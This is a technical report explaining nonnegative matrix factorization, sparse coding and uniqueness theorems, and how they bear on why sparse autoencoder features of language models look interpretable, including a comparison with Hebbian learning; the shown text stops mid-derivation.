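# Nonnegative sparse coding as an explanation of interpretable sparse autoencoder features, and whether Hebbian learning yields them too

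## The question and the methods it involves

Many methods in data analysis describe each data point as a weighted sum of patterns taken from a fixed stock. If x is the data point (an image written out as a list of pixel values, say), the description has the form

x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

The patterns d₁ to dₘ are called dictionary elements, and together they make up the dictionary. The weights c₁ to cₘ are the code of that data point. All data points share one dictionary, but each has its own code. An algorithm has to work out both the dictionary and the codes from the data, and without a further constraint, countless combinations of the two fit equally well.

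Sparsity means that most weights in any one code are zero. Nonnegativity means that no weight can fall below zero, so a pattern can be present or absent but never subtracted. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), which also requires the patterns themselves to be nonnegative, became famous for splitting photographs of faces into parts such as noses and mouths. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split the internal activity of language models into features that people often find easy to name. Their codes are also sparse and usually nonnegative, so nonnegative sparse coding may explain why their features are interpretable. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies a close relative of NMF to language models and describes the result as a "parts-based decomposition".

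A follow-up question is whether Hebbian learning also yields interpretable features. Researchers train SAEs by gradient descent, which adjusts every connection in the direction that most reduces an overall error. Hebbian learning, an old idea from neuroscience, adjusts each connection using only the activity at its two ends. If the constraints are what make features interpretable, a Hebbian network under the same constraints should find similar ones.

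### Sparse coding

Sparse coding means learning a dictionary such that each data point needs only a few nonzero weights. The classic demonstration dates from 1996 and concerns vision. Simple cells, neurons in the part of the cortex that first processes images, respond to edges and stripes of a particular orientation and width at a particular spot. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether such preferences would follow from coding natural images sparsely. They minimized

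E = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · [S(c₁/σ) + … + S(cₘ/σ)]

where x̂ is the reconstruction, S is a function that charges for activity, σ is a scaling constant, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. They tried three forms of S, among them the absolute value |c|, with similar results. To see why such a charge produces sparsity, take two codes of the same length, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Under the absolute value they cost 1 and 1.42. Loading the activity onto one element is cheaper.

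The algorithm alternates between searching for the code with the lowest E for each image, with the dictionary held fixed, and adjusting the dictionary slightly to reduce E averaged over many images. Olshausen and Field ran this with 192 dictionary elements on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest, and the dictionary settled after about 400,000 presentations. Nearly all its elements were small oriented edges and stripes, much like the patterns that simple cells respond to most strongly. By contrast, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds mutually perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch.

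The weights in this experiment could take either sign, so nonnegativity did not cause the localized structure of the result. This counts against nonnegativity as the whole explanation. Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images made from known components (single pixels, gratings, and small overlapping striped patches), and it recovered those components. Photographs do not allow this check because nobody knows their underlying components.

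### Nonnegative matrix factorization

NMF constrains signs and has no sparsity penalty. Put the data points side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their codes as the columns of a matrix C. NMF looks for a dictionary matrix D with

X ≈ DC, with every entry of X, D and C at least zero

Lee and Seung made the case for nonnegativity as a way of finding parts. As Hoyer recounts in *Non-Negative Sparse Coding*, they argued that features which cancel one another by subtraction clash with the intuitive idea of combining parts to form a whole. Their 1999 experiment compared three methods on 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels, with 49 dictionary elements per method. PCA produced "eigenfaces", which are distorted versions of whole faces, and rebuilt each face through a complex mix of additions and cancelling subtractions. Vector quantization, which matches each face to a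 single prototype, also produced whole faces. NMF produced mouths, noses and other facial parts, in several versions and positions.

Once one element adds brightness to a pixel, no other element can remove it. An element can therefore be used without error only where everything in it belongs in the picture, which favours small elements over large ones. The result is a parts-based representation, which describes the data as a sum of components that each cover a piece of the whole and never cancel each other out.

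Lee and Seung also ran NMF with 200 elements on word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles. The word "lead" appeared in two of the elements, once with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and once with "person", "rules" and "law". This 1999 result looks much like a list of SAE features. But they thought NMF would probably fail on objects photographed from very different viewpoints, and they did not consider nonnegativity sufficient by itself for learning parts. The theory that follows covers the conditions under which NMF finds the correct parts.

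Hoyer tested NMF on images of 3 × 3 pixels, made by adding up ten known patterns: six single bars, horizontal and vertical, and four double bars. NMF with six elements found the six single bars. With ten elements it never found the full set, and even lost some of the single bars. A double bar is the sum of two single bars, so six elements already rebuild every image perfectly, and learning the double bars can't reduce the reconstruction error. Hoyer then kept the nonnegativity constraints and added a sparsity penalty equal to λ times the sum of the weights. This method, nonnegative sparse coding, recovered all ten patterns. With all patterns scaled to unit length, the weights for a double bar sum to 1 when it has its own element and to about 1.41 when two single bars make it up, so the penalty favours learning the double bars. Nonnegativity alone was not enough on this toy problem, but Hoyer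 did not test sparsity without nonnegativity on the bars.

A more practical limitation of NMF is that it needs data without negative numbers, while neural network activations often have both signs. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) removed this restriction by starting from k-means clustering. K-means assigns each data point to one of several cluster centres, which amounts to a factorization where the centres form the dictionary and every code contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Semi-NMF lets the code take any nonnegative values and, like k-means, allows dictionary entries of either sign. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* applies this method to language models.

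In a worked example with seven data points, Ding and colleagues found a reconstruction error of 0.27944 for semi-NMF, against 0.27940 for the best possible factorization of the same size without sign constraints. They present this as interpretability without loss of accuracy, but the small difference could also mean that the constraint rules out very little.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

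Most current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revise that list layer by layer. This report often refers to the residual stream, which is the running list that every layer reads and adds to, and the MLP layers, which are blocks of artificial neurons.

Many neurons in neural networks appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network by studying one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each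 property its own direction. A 512-dimensional space can contain only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Properties with nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few properties are active at once. Each neuron then takes part in many directions, so it responds to many unrelated properties.

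Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Dictionary learning, another name for sparse coding, can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not prove that a network uses superposition.

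If superposition does hold, finding the directions is a sparse coding problem with activations as the data. An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that solves this problem approximately:

- encoder: c = ReLU(Ex + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Dc + b′
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (c₁ + … + cₘ)

Here x is an activation vector, E and D are matrices, and b and b′ are constant offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the code is nonnegative. The columns of D are the dictionary elements, and there are normally many more of them than x has dimensions. A feature is one hidden unit together with its dictionary element. Researchers usually fix the length of each element, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and stretching the dictionary to compensate, without making the code any sparser. Hoyer had pointed out the same problem in sparse coding.

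The popular TopK variant drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest hidden values, setting the others to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as common choices of k. This rule alone does not guarantee a nonnegative code, since a negative value could be kept if fewer than k were positive, but that should seldom happen with a dictionary of many thousands of elements.

Apart from the sign constraint, the SAE loss is Olshausen and Field's objective with the absolute value as the sparsity penalty. The main difference is that classical sparse coding searches iteratively for the best code for each data point, while an SAE's encoder computes the code in one pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred the single pass partly because it scales to billions of data points. They also worried that an iterative search might be "too strong" and could extract features that the network itself cannot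 access.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and found features for apostrophes and legal terms, among others. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and studied the 4,096-feature dictionary in detail. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, scaled the method up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature fired on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving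 up to 35% unexplained, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

The table sets out the sign constraints.

| Method | Data | Dictionary | Code | Explicit push towards sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | either sign | either sign | either sign | yes |
| NMF | nonnegative | nonnegative | nonnegative | no |
| Nonnegative sparse coding | nonnegative | nonnegative | nonnegative | yes |
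| Semi-NMF | either sign | either sign | nonnegative | no |
| SAE | either sign | either sign | nonnegative | yes |

So an SAE is much closer to semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty than to NMF. The argument about faces needs a nonnegative dictionary as well as a nonnegative code. An SAE's code is nonnegative, but its dictionary can have negative entries, so features can cancel each other. For example, if two features with dictionary elements (1, 1) and (1, −1) both fire with weight 1, their sum is (2, 0), and the second coordinate has cancelled out. The label "parts-based" therefore does not automatically transfer from Lee and Seung's faces to a language model.

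### How researchers judge interpretability

The simplest test is to rank texts by how strongly a feature fires on them and read the top few. It is quick and often persuasive, but it leaves out the weaker activations. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined fired mostly on apostrophes when strongly active, but also on other punctuation at lower levels. Someone who read only the top examples would have missed the other punctuation, though that is a fairly benign omission.

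Automated interpretability scores are meant to be less selective. A language model reads samples of text on which the feature fires and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on other samples, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one dictionary, in arbitrary order. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, below the zero expected from guessing. The other three scored 0.57, 0.33 and 0.19. The claim that the features are "highly interpretable" is thus about averages. On average, SAE features scored higher than single coordinates, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA, which looks for statistically independent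 components), at least in the early layers. ICA scored as well as the SAE by layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well a description fits the text on which the feature fires. How well any such score separates meaningful features from arbitrary ones is disputed, and later experiments bear on this question.

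In probing, the researcher chooses a concept, trains a simple classifier to detect it in the activations, and compares the classifier with the feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. A probe for the first letter reveals this failure, called feature absorption, whereas reading the feature's top examples would not.

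In steering, the researcher intervenes on the network by raising, lowering or removing a feature's contribution to the activations, then watches the output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature, the main effect was to make the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as one would hope. They also tried to change how a model completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ___" by swapping in feature values from a sentence with a different name. This took fewer swaps with SAE features than with principal components.

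The comparison included an SAE trained without a sparsity penalty, which did not share the advantage even though its ReLU kept its code nonnegative. This is only one task, and it concerns control over the output more than how features look to a reader, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nonnegativity alone explains why features are interpretable.

Top examples and automated scores test whether a feature looks interpretable to a person or a language model. Steering gives evidence on whether the network uses the feature, although the network may also respond to a change in its activations that would never occur in normal operation. Probing can show that a feature matches a concept chosen in advance. None of these tests can establish that the features are the true components of the data, which requires data whose components are already known, such as Hoyer's bars.

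### Hebbian learning

Hebbian learning, which takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. For the connection from input i to unit k, the basic rule is

Δwₖᵢ = η · xᵢ · yₖ

where xᵢ is the input, yₖ is the unit's output and η is a small learning rate. It is a local rule: both quantities are available at the connection itself.

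Gradient descent on the SAE loss does something else. For a hidden unit k that is active, the change in the encoder connection from input i works out as

ΔEₖᵢ = η · xᵢ · [2 dₖ · (x − x̂) − λ]

The input xᵢ appears again, but a bracketed term replaces the unit's own output. This term measures how much the loss would fall if unit k fired a little more. Computing it requires the reconstruction error at every coordinate and the whole dictionary element dₖ, neither of which is available at the encoder connection. In deeper networks, the standard procedure, backpropagation, carries such error signals backward through all the later layers. Most neuroscientists have doubted that brains can do this directly.

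The dictionary half of the problem is closer to Hebbian learning. In both Olshausen and Field's algorithm and the SAE, the change in dictionary element k at coordinate i is proportional to cₖ · (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), the unit's activity times the reconstruction error. Olshausen and Field said their learning rule has "a local network implementation". That is fair if some circuit delivers the error to each connection, but the error depends on every active unit at once, so the circuit must combine contributions from all of them.

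Under the basic Hebbian rule, weights grow without limit, and nothing stops all the units from learning the same pattern. Refinements such as Sanger's rule fix both problems, but with linear units they perform PCA. The most straightforward Hebbian network therefore learns the kind of components PCA produced in the face experiment, which are spread out and cancel one another through opposite signs. In a companion article, Olshausen and Field (1996) note that earlier attempts of this kind failed to produce a full set of patterns resembling those of simple cells. The network needs an addition, such as a nonlinearity or competition between units.

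### Three separate questions

One part of the question is whether the theory of parts applies to SAEs at all. The mathematical results about NMF concern nonnegative dictionaries, but SAE dictionaries have mixed signs and are usually far larger than the dimension of the data. Some of the theory may still apply to SAEs, but someone has to check which assumptions hold.

Another question is whether sparsity or nonnegativity makes the features look interpretable. Olshausen and Field got recognizable features from sparsity without nonnegativity, Lee and Seung got them from nonnegativity without a sparsity penalty, and on Hoyer's bars data nonnegativity worked only with a sparsity penalty added. In language models, neither constraint could be responsible if text has so many regularities that almost any direction can be given a plausible description. Testing these explanations requires experiments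 that change one constraint at a time and include proper baselines.

Another question is whether the learning rule matters. If nonnegativity and sparsity are enough to produce the features, a suitable Hebbian network should learn much the same ones as gradient descent does. If it reliably learns different features, an explanation based on those constraints is missing something about how the features are learned.

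## Theory: when nonnegative factorization finds the true parts

NMF can perfectly rebuild a set of images made by adding up known parts without finding those parts, because a different set of nonnegative parts might rebuild the images equally well. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) asked when only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its elements. Statisticians call this property identifiability. Order and scale can never be settled, because reordering the elements along with their weights, or doubling an element and halving its weights, doesn't change the rebuilt images.

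Without constraints, D and C are not identifiable, because DC = (DQ)(Q⁻¹C) for any invertible matrix Q. Sign constraints exclude each Q that puts a negative number into DQ or Q⁻¹C. Whether they exclude enough matrices to make D and C identifiable depends on the data.

### A cone around the data

Donoho and Stodden restated the problem geometrically. An image with p pixels is a point in p-dimensional space, and because brightness can't be negative, all images lie in the positive orthant, the region where every coordinate is at least zero. The nonnegative combinations of the dictionary elements form a cone with its tip at the origin. A data point has a nonnegative code exactly when it lies inside this cone, and the dictionary is nonnegative exactly when the cone lies inside the orthant. An exact NMF with m elements is therefore a cone with m edges that contains the data and stays within the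 orthant.

With two pixels, the orthant is a quadrant and the cone is a wedge. The data points (2, 1) and (1, 2) both lie in the wedge with edges through (1, 0) and (0, 1). They also lie in the narrower wedge with edges through (3, 1) and (1, 3), since (2, 1) = 5/8 · (3, 1) + 1/8 · (1, 3). Infinitely many other wedges contain them too. If the data also include (1, 0) and (0, 1), the wedge must reach both axes without crossing either, so it can only be the full quadrant.

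The solution is no longer unique if only the code has to be nonnegative, as in semi-NMF. A wedge with edges through (2, −1) and (−1, 2) contains all four points; for example, (1, 0) = 2/3 · (2, −1) + 1/3 · (−1, 2). A wider wedge would also work. Donoho and Stodden conclude that a nonnegative code alone is not enough to make the problem well defined.

Even together, the two constraints don't determine a unique set of elements if every pixel of every image has some minimum brightness. One valid set has elements that each light a single pixel. Adding a small brightness δ to every pixel of every element narrows the cone slightly, but the data still fit inside if δ is small enough. In the two-pixel example, δ = 0.5 turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which gives the (3, 1) and (1, 3) wedge again.

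However, this argument starts from a dictionary with as many elements as pixels, and NMF normally uses far fewer. In *Theorems on Positive Data*, Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008) constructed a 6 × 6 data matrix with a smallest entry of 0.09 and only one factorization into three parts. So strictly positive data can have a unique factorization, but the code and the dictionary must both contain zeros.

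Laurberg and colleagues also proved which zeros are indispensable. Suppose that every image with a hat also contains a head. Then

d_hat · c_hat + d_head · c_head = (d_hat + k · d_head) · c_hat + d_head · (c_head − k · c_hat)

and for small enough k the last bracket stays nonnegative. An element for "hat plus a bit of head" fits the images as well as the hat does. To prevent this, the data need an image with a hat and no head, and likewise for every other ordered pair of parts. The same has to hold for pixels: each part needs, for every other part, a pixel that it lights and the other doesn't.

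### Donoho and Stodden's theorem

The factorization can be unique even if the data don't fill the whole orthant. With three pixels, the points in the orthant whose brightnesses add up to 1 form an equilateral triangle. A three-element factorization is a triangle inside this one that encloses the data. If the data fill the circle inscribed in the big triangle, the big triangle is the only factorization, because no triangle around a circle is smaller than the equilateral one that just encloses it. Donoho and Stodden proved the equivalent in any number of dimensions, for a round "ice-cream cone" that touches every wall of the orthant.

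They then described a family of images with P parts, each of which can take A positions. The dictionary has one element for each part in each position, which makes A · P elements. The images obey three rules:

- Generative model: each image is a sum of these elements, with nonnegative elements and nonnegative weights.
- Separability: each element has a pixel that it alone can light.
- Complete sampling: all combinations of positions occur in the data.

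Their theorem states that only one cone with A · P edges then contains the data and lies within both the orthant and the span of the true elements. As a corollary, any exact NMF of that size recovers the true elements.

The proof uses the walls of the true cone, one opposite each element. The wall opposite an element consists of the points that don't use it, so it contains every image in which the element's part takes another position. If a wall contains A · P − 1 linearly independent points, they fix its position. To find such points, Donoho and Stodden took each of the other elements and averaged all the images on the wall that use it. They then used dual cones. The dual of a cone consists of all directions that have a nonnegative inner product with every point in the cone. Duality reverses containment, so the dual of any rival cone must lie between the dual of the true cone and the dual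 of the data. Each fixed wall becomes an edge that these two duals share. The rival's dual must have the same edges, and a cone's edges determine it, so the rival is the true cone.

To test the theory, Donoho and Stodden built the Swimmer dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images, each showing a stick figure with a 12-pixel torso and four 6-pixel limbs. Each limb can take four positions, and the dataset has one image for each of the 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Lee and Seung's NMF code recovered all 16 limb positions, but it did not isolate the torso, and faint "ghosts" of the torso appeared in several of the recovered limbs. Donoho and Stodden had expected trouble with the torso because a region that never changes violates their rules, but they considered the violation minor.

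*A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2016) shows that the torso gives the Swimmer dataset infinitely many exact factorizations. Every image contains the torso and exactly one position of each limb, so a factorization can attach the torso to all four positions of any one limb, or split it between limbs in any proportion, and still reproduce the images exactly. Without the torso, there is only one exact factorization.

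Their result also covers a pixel that one arm lights in all four of its positions, such as a shoulder, so the torso is not the only possible cause. Images with a shoulder can satisfy all three rules and still have infinitely many factorizations, which means Donoho and Stodden's corollary is too strong. The theorem still holds because it only considers cones within the span of the true elements, but NMF isn't given that span.

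The proof also has a gap, because it treats the averaged images as linearly independent on the grounds that each lights only one of the exclusive pixels. But an image with the left arm raised also shows the other three limbs in some position, so its average lights their pixels too. The weights of each limb's four positions always add up to the same total, so the images produced by Swimmer's 16 elements span only 13 dimensions, and no wall can contain 15 independent ones. Pan and Doshi-Velez proved that the data in such families always span fewer dimensions than there are elements.

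They also found a counterexample with two parts that each have two positions. That family has four images and four elements, so each image can be its own element. They restated the theorem for three or more positions. A counting argument supports the restated version, at least for two parts. Three positions give nine images and six elements. Each image needs either a separate element for each of its parts or a combined element that no other image can use, and six elements are enough only if each one is a single part.

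### Sufficiently scattered data

Complete sampling is a lot to ask of real data. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014), in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, proved uniqueness under a condition that drops it, along with separability. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, explain it with the same geometry as before, now applied to the codes instead of the images. With three parts and codes scaled to sum to 1, every code is a point in a triangle, and the corners are the codes that use a single part. In Fu and colleagues' version of separability, some data point has to sit at each corner, so each part has to occur alone somewhere. Codes are sufficiently scattered if the region they span contains the circle inscribed in the triangle, with a little room to spare. For m parts, the region has to contain every nonnegative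 code c with

c₁ + … + cₘ ≥ √(m − 1) · ‖c‖

and no rotated copy of the orthant may contain all the codes, apart from copies that merely relabel the axes. If the codes and the rows of the dictionary are both sufficiently scattered, NMF has only one exact solution.

Laurberg and colleagues' example shows when the factorization stops being unique. It has six data points, each with one part at strength 1, another at strength α, and the third absent. The dictionary follows the same pattern over six pixels. The codes lie on the sides of the triangle, two per side, and move from the corners towards the midpoints as α grows from 0 to 1. A short calculation shows that the hexagon they form contains the inscribed circle, with a gap between the circle and the edges that cut off the triangle's corners, only if α is below 1/2. Laurberg and colleagues found a unique factorization for α = 0.1 and 0.3, and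 more than one for 0.5 and 0.7.

So no data point has to contain only one part, but the codes do need zeros. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (2024) notes that nonnegativity is typically not enough for uniqueness, and that the sufficiently scattered condition requires some sparsity in both factors. The theory of plain NMF therefore already includes sparsity as a property the data must have, even without a sparsity penalty.

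*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states explicitly that the theorem requires the number of parts to equal the rank of the data matrix, which is the number of dimensions the data span. This requirement excludes Swimmer, which has 16 elements in 13 dimensions, and any dictionary with more elements than the data have dimensions. The theorem's condition on the true code and dictionary is also hard to check, because those are what the user of NMF is trying to find. Huang and colleagues showed that checking it is NP-complete even when the factors are known, which means that no known algorithm stays fast on all large cases.

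Where identifiability holds, it can make a visible difference. Fu and colleagues compare five topics that two methods extracted from 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model without a known identifiability guarantee, put a strike at General Motors and a school shooting in Arkansas into one topic, while a method with a guarantee separated them. This is only one example, but the mixed topic also consists of plausible news words, so a reader who didn't know the events might well have found a name for it.

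Laurberg and colleagues proved that if the noise-free factorization is unique, sufficiently small noise causes only a small error in the estimated parts. Larger errors can change which parts NMF learns, depending on the kind of error. They tested this on images composed of a dog, a man and the sun, where the dog and the man overlap. Under random noise, the learned parts remained noisy versions of the three originals. They also made the overlapping pixels less bright than the sum of the two figures, as happens when one object hides another. Once this departure from additivity was large enough, NMF learned the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself, which are all nonnegative and localized but are not original parts.

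### The cost of finding the parts

A unique factorization is useful only if an algorithm can find it. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) cites Vavasis's proof that exact NMF is NP-hard, and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of parts m. However, the exponent grows roughly as m² · 2ᵐ, which is about 100,000 for ten parts. The paper also shows that no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than m, unless a standard logic problem called 3-SAT is much easier than computer scientists believe.

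Separability removes the difficulty because each part then has a pixel that belongs to no other part. That pixel's brightness across the images is proportional to the weight of its part, and every other pixel's brightness is a nonnegative mixture of the brightnesses of these exclusive pixels. An algorithm can therefore look for pixels that aren't mixtures of the others, and Arora and colleagues proved that this takes polynomial time even when there are many parts. Their method tolerates some noise and does not need complete sampling. They consider approximate separability a mild assumption in practice. For text, it means that each topic has a word that hardly ever occurs in other topics.

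Everyday NMF programs don't use this method. They start from random values and improve the code and the dictionary in small steps. Hoyer's algorithm for nonnegative sparse coding, for example, updates each weight by

cₖ ← cₖ · (dₖ · x) / (dₖ · x̂ + λ)

A weight rises if its element matches the image better than it matches the current reconstruction by more than the sparsity penalty λ. Each update multiplies the weight by a nonnegative factor, so the weight can't become negative. In practice, these updates find the best code when the dictionary is fixed, but they may reach only a locally best solution when both the dictionary and the code are unknown. Wrong parts may therefore result from either the data or the search.

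### Independent sources

Statistical independence can also make the true components recoverable. Plumbley (2002), in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis*, considered hidden signals, called sources, that are nonnegative, independent of one another, and "well grounded", meaning that each has a nonzero probability of being arbitrarily close to zero. An observer sees only linear mixtures of these sources. A standard step called whitening makes the mixtures uncorrelated with equal variance, so that they differ from the sources only by a rotation (possibly with a reflection). Plumbley proved that a further rotation recovers the sources, up to their order, if and only if its output is nonnegative.

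Two independent, well-grounded sources produce points near both edges of the quadrant, including some where one source is near zero and the other is large. Any rotation, except one that swaps the axes, pushes some of these points out of the quadrant.

*Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (2017) points out that only the sources have to be nonnegative, while the mixing matrix, which corresponds to the dictionary, can have entries of either sign. A nonnegative code alone never gave a unique answer for the widening wedge, but this method also whitens the data. If the sources are independent, whitening leaves only rotations to choose from, and rotating a wedge doesn't widen it.

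Donoho and Stodden objected that Plumbley's result is about independent component analysis, not NMF. In images of an object with moving parts, an arm can't point up and down at once, so the elements for its positions exclude each other and therefore aren't independent. The objection is right for Swimmer, but it doesn't make Plumbley's result less useful for other data. Donoho and Stodden's theorem also doesn't cover mixed-sign dictionaries.

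### Where plain NMF misses the parts

None of these results explains why NMF found noses and mouths in Lee and Seung's photographs, because nobody has shown that face photographs are separable or sufficiently scattered. The finding also depends on the photographs. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, reproduced it on the same collection, CBCL, but plain NMF learned whole faces on another collection, ORL. Other researchers had already reported the ORL result and attributed the difference mainly to alignment, since the ORL faces are less carefully lined up. If noses fall on different pixels in different photographs, a small nose-shaped element fits few of them. Fu and colleagues obtained facial parts from a third collection, of 13,232 images.

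Hoyer's remedy was to set the degree of sparsity directly. For a list x of n numbers, he defined

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

The value is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. The list (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59. Hoyer applied the constraint either to the dictionary elements, so that each covers few pixels, or to the code, so that each element occurs in few images. After every learning step, the algorithm replaces the constrained values with the nearest nonnegative values that have the chosen sparseness. Besides faces, he used patches of natural images, which he first split into two nonnegative channels for positive and negative contrast.

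| Images | Constraint | Learned elements |
|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | none | facial parts |
| CBCL faces | dictionary sparseness 0.8 | facial parts |
| CBCL faces | dictionary sparseness 0.2 | whole faces |
| CBCL faces | code sparseness 0.8 | whole faces |
| ORL faces | none | whole faces |
| ORL faces | dictionary sparseness raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | change from whole faces to parts |
| natural image patches | none | round blobs |
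| natural image patches | code sparseness 0.85 | oriented edges and lines |

The parts in the ORL result are unsurprising, because requiring each element to cover few pixels comes close to requiring parts. The natural image patches are a better test, because Hoyer constrained only the code there and the elements still changed from blobs to edges.

On the CBCL faces, however, requiring a sparse code eliminated the parts that plain NMF had found. If each element may occur in only a few images, it has to account for more of each image, so it becomes more like a whole face. The same effect produced the double bars in Hoyer's earlier experiment, where they were correct because he had put them into the data. If he had used only single bars that often occurred side by side, the sparsity penalty could still have produced double bars.

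Nonnegativity therefore gives parts only if the data already vary in the right way or the factorization includes a sparsity constraint suited to the data. Sparse autoencoders apply their sparsity constraint to the code, and this kind of constraint can favour either parts or wholes.

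## Theory: which of those conditions hold for sparse autoencoders

The uniqueness theorems for NMF depend on assumptions about signs, the number of parts, and which parts occur together. An SAE trained on a language model violates all three assumptions.

An SAE's dictionary can have entries of either sign, so the wedge in the two-pixel example can widen. The theorem about sufficiently scattered data also does not cover dictionaries with more elements than the data have dimensions, which includes most SAE dictionaries.

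Language doesn't meet even Laurberg and colleagues' requirement on combinations, that each part sometimes occurs without each of the others. Every labrador is a dog, so the concept "labrador" never occurs without the concept "dog", just as the hat never appeared without a head.

Sparsity can make up for the missing sign constraint. With unit-length elements along the axes, the weights for the two-pixel data points (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) add up to 1, 1, 3 and 3. Unit-length elements along (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also rebuild every point exactly, but the sums are all √5 ≈ 2.24 times as large. A penalty on the sum of the weights therefore favours the narrowest wedge that contains the data.

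The penalty causes a problem, however, when the dictionary has spare elements. It favours a third element along (2, 1) even if that point is only the sum of two parts, as it favoured the double bars in Hoyer's experiment.

### Encoders as single steps of sparse coding

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, showed that the link between SAEs and nonnegative sparse coding is exact in one respect: the three common SAE encoders have the form of a single step of a standard sparse coding algorithm. The algorithm looks for the code c that minimizes

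½‖x − (Dc + b′)‖² + λ · R(c)

where R is a penalty on the code and the dictionary stays fixed. Each step first moves the code in the direction that most reduces the reconstruction error. It then adjusts every weight to the value that best balances staying close to the result against paying the penalty. If the code starts at zero and the step has size 1, the first half of the step gives

u = Dᵀ(x − b′)

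so uⱼ measures how well element j matches the data point. The second half depends on the penalty:

| Penalty, with the code kept nonnegative | Weight after one step | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| λ times the sum of the weights | uⱼ − λ if that is positive, otherwise 0 | ReLU |
| λ times the number of nonzero weights | uⱼ if it is at least √(2λ), otherwise 0 | JumpReLU |
| none for up to k nonzero weights, with more forbidden | uⱼ if it is positive and among the k largest, otherwise 0 | TopK |

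Setting a weight u to zero adds ½u² to the error, and keeping it adds a penalty of λ, so JumpReLU keeps u only when it exceeds √(2λ). An SAE replaces Dᵀ with a trained matrix E and also trains the offsets, which can absorb the λ in the ReLU row.

One step is usually not enough to find the best code. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the data point is (1, 0). The first element equals the data point, so the best code uses that element alone. But a single step gives u = (1, 0.8), and both features fire unless λ is large. Further steps would correct this, because an active feature suppresses others whose elements overlap with its own. A trained encoder can also correct it here by making the second feature's input weights perpendicular to the first element. But with more features than dimensions, no encoder can cancel all the overlaps.

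### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, sets the encoder aside and studies the best possible dictionary and codes. The objective is to minimize the average over all data points of

‖x − (Dc + b′)‖² + 2λ · (c₁ + … + cₘ)

with nonnegative codes and dictionary elements of length 1. This is the SAE loss without the encoder, apart from a factor of 2 that simplifies the algebra. Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose. The question is only which dictionaries can be optimal for given data.

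At an optimum, no small change to the dictionary and the codes can lower the loss. One such change is the one that turned a hat into "hat plus a bit of head". Take two features i and j, and replace the element dⱼ with dⱼ + ε · dᵢ, where ε is a small positive number. The reconstruction stays the same if the weight of feature i falls by ε · cⱼ at every data point. This affects the average penalty in three ways:

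- The lower weights of feature i save ε · mean(cⱼ).
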